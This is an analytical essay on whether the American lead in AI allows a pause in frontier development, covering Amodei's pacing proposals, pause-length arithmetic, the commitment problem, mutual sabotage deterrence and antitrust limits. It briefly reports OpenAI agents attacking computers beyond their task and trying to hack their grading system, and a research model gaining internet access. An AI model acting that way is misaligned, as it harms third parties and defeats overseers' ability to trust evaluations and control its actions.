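The example may exaggerate how much a government is needed. The model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, whereas an American developer probably fears a Chinese victory more than a domestic rival's. If enmity among the American teams were 0.25, the leader could reach a safety level of 0.1 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4 without any law. The teams also choose their precautions only once, so the model can't show how a lead might grow or shrink during a pause.

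### A lead as time to spend

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed using the American lead to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for doing so now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that graded them.

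Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks researchers could learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: independent evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with China as far as possible. It would not halt training. Qian quotes the essay's main constraint, that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

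How long a pause can last depends on the lead over the nearest rival that keeps going. Suppose a company is 2 months ahead of the next American developer and 6.5 months ahead of the best Chinese one, with the 6.5-month lead at the lower end of most estimates. The company can pause alone for 2 months before it loses first place, but if the government makes all the American companies pause, they can stop for 6.5 months before the Chinese developer catches up with the leader.

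A pause gives up more progress when AI is improving quickly. METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. In November 2026, it estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months.

| Who pauses | Nearest rival that continues | Longest pause | Growth in task length at the current pace |
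|---|---|---|---|
| One American company | American, 2 months behind | 2 months | 2^(2/3.6) ≈ 1.5 times |
| All American companies | Chinese, 6.5 months behind | 6.5 months | 2^(6.5/3.6) ≈ 3.5 times |

In METR's tests, the best public models could do tasks that take people up to 27 hours. On these assumptions, a Chinese model 6.5 months behind could do tasks of up to about eight hours, and Chinese developers would reach 27 hours just as the American pause ended.

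Slowing down gives no more extra time for safety work than stopping. If the American companies worked at half speed, their 6.5-month lead would last 13 months, but they would make 6.5 months of progress in that period, so they would gain only 6.5 months for safety work. A government that wanted to keep three months of the lead in reserve, in case it had misjudged the gap, could use only 3.5 months.

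The American lead alone is therefore too short for the year or two that Amodei wants. China would have to slow down too, or the lead would have to grow. But the lead might last longer than the calculation suggests, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to copy during an American slowdown. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that China would push the frontier very far by itself. If Chinese progress fell to half its current speed, the Americans could pause for 13 months.

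### A speed limit on self-improvement

In November, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into a proposal for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the proposal includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Safety research would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

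The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is hopelessly short. He supposes that Claude would take six more generations to go from the start of self-improvement to a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, less than half of the American lead of about 200 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, under the proposed law, would add at most 360 to 540 days. The real delays would be shorter, because companies could keep using their older models for research while they waited, but the law could still use up the whole lead if China kept going.

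### Would any lead be large enough?

Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Several said they wanted tighter chip controls and measures against distillation first, so that the United States would be more comfortable slowing down. The September essay calls for a lead "as large as possible", a target that nobody can ever say they have reached.

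Qian sees this as mainly a psychological problem, which better benchmark results won't solve. If so, the demand to get ahead before regulating could block regulation permanently.

Donald Trump claims a lead of at least a year but still refuses to slow down, which supports this objection. Kumari (2026) quotes his reason in *AI slow down*: "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who believes that wants to protect a lead, and a longer lead doesn't make slowing down any more acceptable to them.

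Amodei and thezvi both think the United States is already far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. A government that meant to slow down eventually could also commit in advance to doing so once the lead reached a specific size. For example, it could require longer safety testing whenever the American lead exceeded six months on an agreed index.

How a country widens its lead also matters. Suppose AI will reach a dangerous level after 12 more months of progress at today's pace. American companies speed up by half for six months and make nine months of progress. If China's pace doesn't change, their lead grows by three months. They then pause for three months and make the last three months of progress at the old pace. They reach the dangerous level after 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 months, the same as if they had never sped up or paused. If China copied enough that the lead grew by only two months,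 the American companies could pause for just two months and would reach the dangerous level a month early.

Sprinting before pausing would give researchers more capable models to study during the pause, which may make each month of safety work more useful. But the companies would have to get through the sprint without an accident and then stop. Amodei admits to a similar tension in Anthropic's strategy, since being the leading company gives it more influence over safety standards but also speeds up the whole field.

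Slowing the follower widens the lead without this drawback. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, argues against this approach using a model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a cautious leader pauses while the follower races. In that model, the follower stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when it has fewer chips.

A weaker follower may still choose to race, but it is less dangerous. In one case that Roussel and colleagues examine, racing against a paused leader raises the follower's chance of winning from 5% to 19%. If chip controls cut its chance without racing to 1%, racing raises that to only about 4%. The model puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% if a racer wins, so the overall risk falls from about 3% to less than 1%. The leader can therefore pause much more safely.

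### Why an offer to slow down can look like a trap

The American proposals combine restraint with measures that would leave China further behind. Amodei wants safety talks with Beijing but also wants to keep export controls in place. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that such a plan would slow China more than the United States.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Global Times said this would "exclude China from the global AI governance system". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China's behaviour would probably depend on what it expected the Americans to do with that advantage, and promises of good intentions would not be enough to reassure it.

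A pause that China could check would be more convincing. The New Indian Express says the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they could not. Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the American and Soviet agreements of the 1970s that capped missile launchers, which satellites could count. A pause in AI development would be harder to check from outside, because a data centre where AI is training its successor looks the same as one answering users' questions.

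Governments could inspect such a data centre from inside, but each would have to show its rival some of its most valuable technology. Evaluators already work inside some American companies, though the Chinese government may not trust people those companies let in. In the role-playing games run by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, players who had agreed to slow down struggled to trust each other and often resorted to deception.

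### How a lead can provoke the side behind

A follower might attack a leader that has no plans to harm it, because a state that will soon become much stronger can't make a believable promise not to use that strength later. Political scientists call this the commitment problem, and James Fearon explained it in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

Suppose two states will divide something worth 100, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each of them. Today the follower has an even chance of winning, so a war is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to it. Once the leader finishes its AI, the follower's chance will drop to 10%, and a war will be worth 10 − 20 = −10. Both states would prefer a peaceful split of 50 each to a war today. But the follower knows that the leader could later give it nothing, because fighting would then leave the follower even worse off. It may therefore attack now, while a war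 is still worth 30.

The problem is worse when the leader's AI will shift the balance of power greatly. If the follower's chance of winning would fall only to 45%, a later war would still be worth 25 to it, so the leader would have to leave it at least that much. The leader could make up the other 5 with a concession today. If the chance would fall to 10%, the leader would have to hand over something worth 30 today and be unable to take it back later. It is hard to think of anything the follower could be sure of keeping against a state with overwhelming power.

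The example is less alarming because China has nuclear weapons. If those weapons would still deter a country with far better AI, China could count on keeping its independence and would have less reason to attack early. The danger comes from believing that AI will defeat the nuclear deterrent. After watching their games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to see an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical to a good outcome.

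Slowing down could ease the commitment problem by narrowing the lead that the follower fears, but only if the follower can see it happening. A secret pause would leave the follower just as afraid, and a pause that starts only after the leader has overwhelming strength would come too late to reassure it.

### Mutual sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine that any attacker would be destroyed too. Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival about to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project. It might hack in to corrupt a training run or, in the extreme case, bomb a data centre. Knowing this, neither side would try for dominance.

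Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects anyway. They want governments to make this more predictable by agreeing on warnings, inspections and gradually harsher responses. Their suggested red line is fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation.

American AI projects are exposed to sabotage because their data centres are hard to hide and, as Hendrycks and Khoja note, security at most labs is remarkably lax. But the American lead is spread over several companies and many sites. An attacker that destroyed one data centre would leave the others running, and copies of a finished model could survive elsewhere.

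Researchers at the think tank RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage has lost it anyway, so it gains very little by stopping, and it might succeed if it continues. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force a determined state to spend money on protection and push it towards safer methods. With this reply, they partly give up on deterrence, because they are defending sabotage as a way to slow a project down. To stop a state, the threatened penalty would have to be much worse than losing the project, and that brings back the danger of war.

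A second group of objections concerns what states can observe. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence. Or they might miss a new method that needs few chips, much as DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials. If each side also fears that the other will strike on a false alarm, it has a reason to strike first. Spying also creates a risk of theft, because an agent who can monitor a rival's progress can steal its methods.

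Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. States would have bad intelligence about their rivals even without MAIM, but a false alarm is more dangerous when a state has already prepared to sabotage its rival and can act on it.

The red line may also be hard to recognise. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt superintelligence development, calls the proposal's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A foreign intelligence service would struggle to tell when people had stopped making the remaining decisions.

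A rival's ability to respond also depends on how quickly automated research produces superintelligence. The critic David Abecassis thinks fully automated research could do so within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months or years. If they are right, a country 6.5 months behind would have some time to act, but it would also know that its best chance to stop the leader was early, when the evidence was weakest.

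### Who paused in 2026?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. According to The Next Web, the organisers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited that decision in November. The decision fits the worked example, since a company with a domestic rival two months behind can't keep a promise to pause for as long as safety requires without losing first place.

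Companies did pause some work, though. In August OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

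Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Diario TI adds that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Anthropic describes these measures as experiments, so it has made no permanent commitment to replace the one it dropped.

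Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. At METR's doubling time, task length increases by about 30% in six weeks. Each of these pauses was shorter than the two months that a company could pause in the example. Other companies kept going, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

OpenAI and Anthropic were the two leading developers, so their pauses are some evidence that a lead makes it easier to slow down. But the leaders also have the most dangerous models, and OpenAI's second pause followed a security failure at the company. A company further behind might also have paused after a similar failure. None of these cases shows that a company would accept a pause long enough for a competitor to overtake it.

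### Can the companies agree to slow down?

The American companies would have to slow down together to use the 6.5-month lead for this purpose, and antitrust law makes that risky. Each company may legally decide on its own to work more slowly, but competitors that agree to limit what they produce can break the law, even if their reasons are good. Having few frontier developers makes an agreement easier to reach, but it also makes customers and regulators more suspicious of any agreement.

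Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the September essay soon after it came out. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Public support for the same idea is weak evidence of an agreement, especially since the executives set no common limit. But the suit may discourage companies from discussing the specific limits that a coordinated slowdown would need.

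Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the argument that companies should start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time. Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. His view is compatible with Amodei's request, since companies can share research on making models safe without agreeing on how fast to build them. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption in November, most opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators.

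A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with each other. Amodei's proposed legislation would do this. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and permanently ban superintelligent AI. The September White House accord does not limit the speed of development, and Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" the same month. Until Congress or the president acts, each company can safely count only on its own lead over the next American developer.
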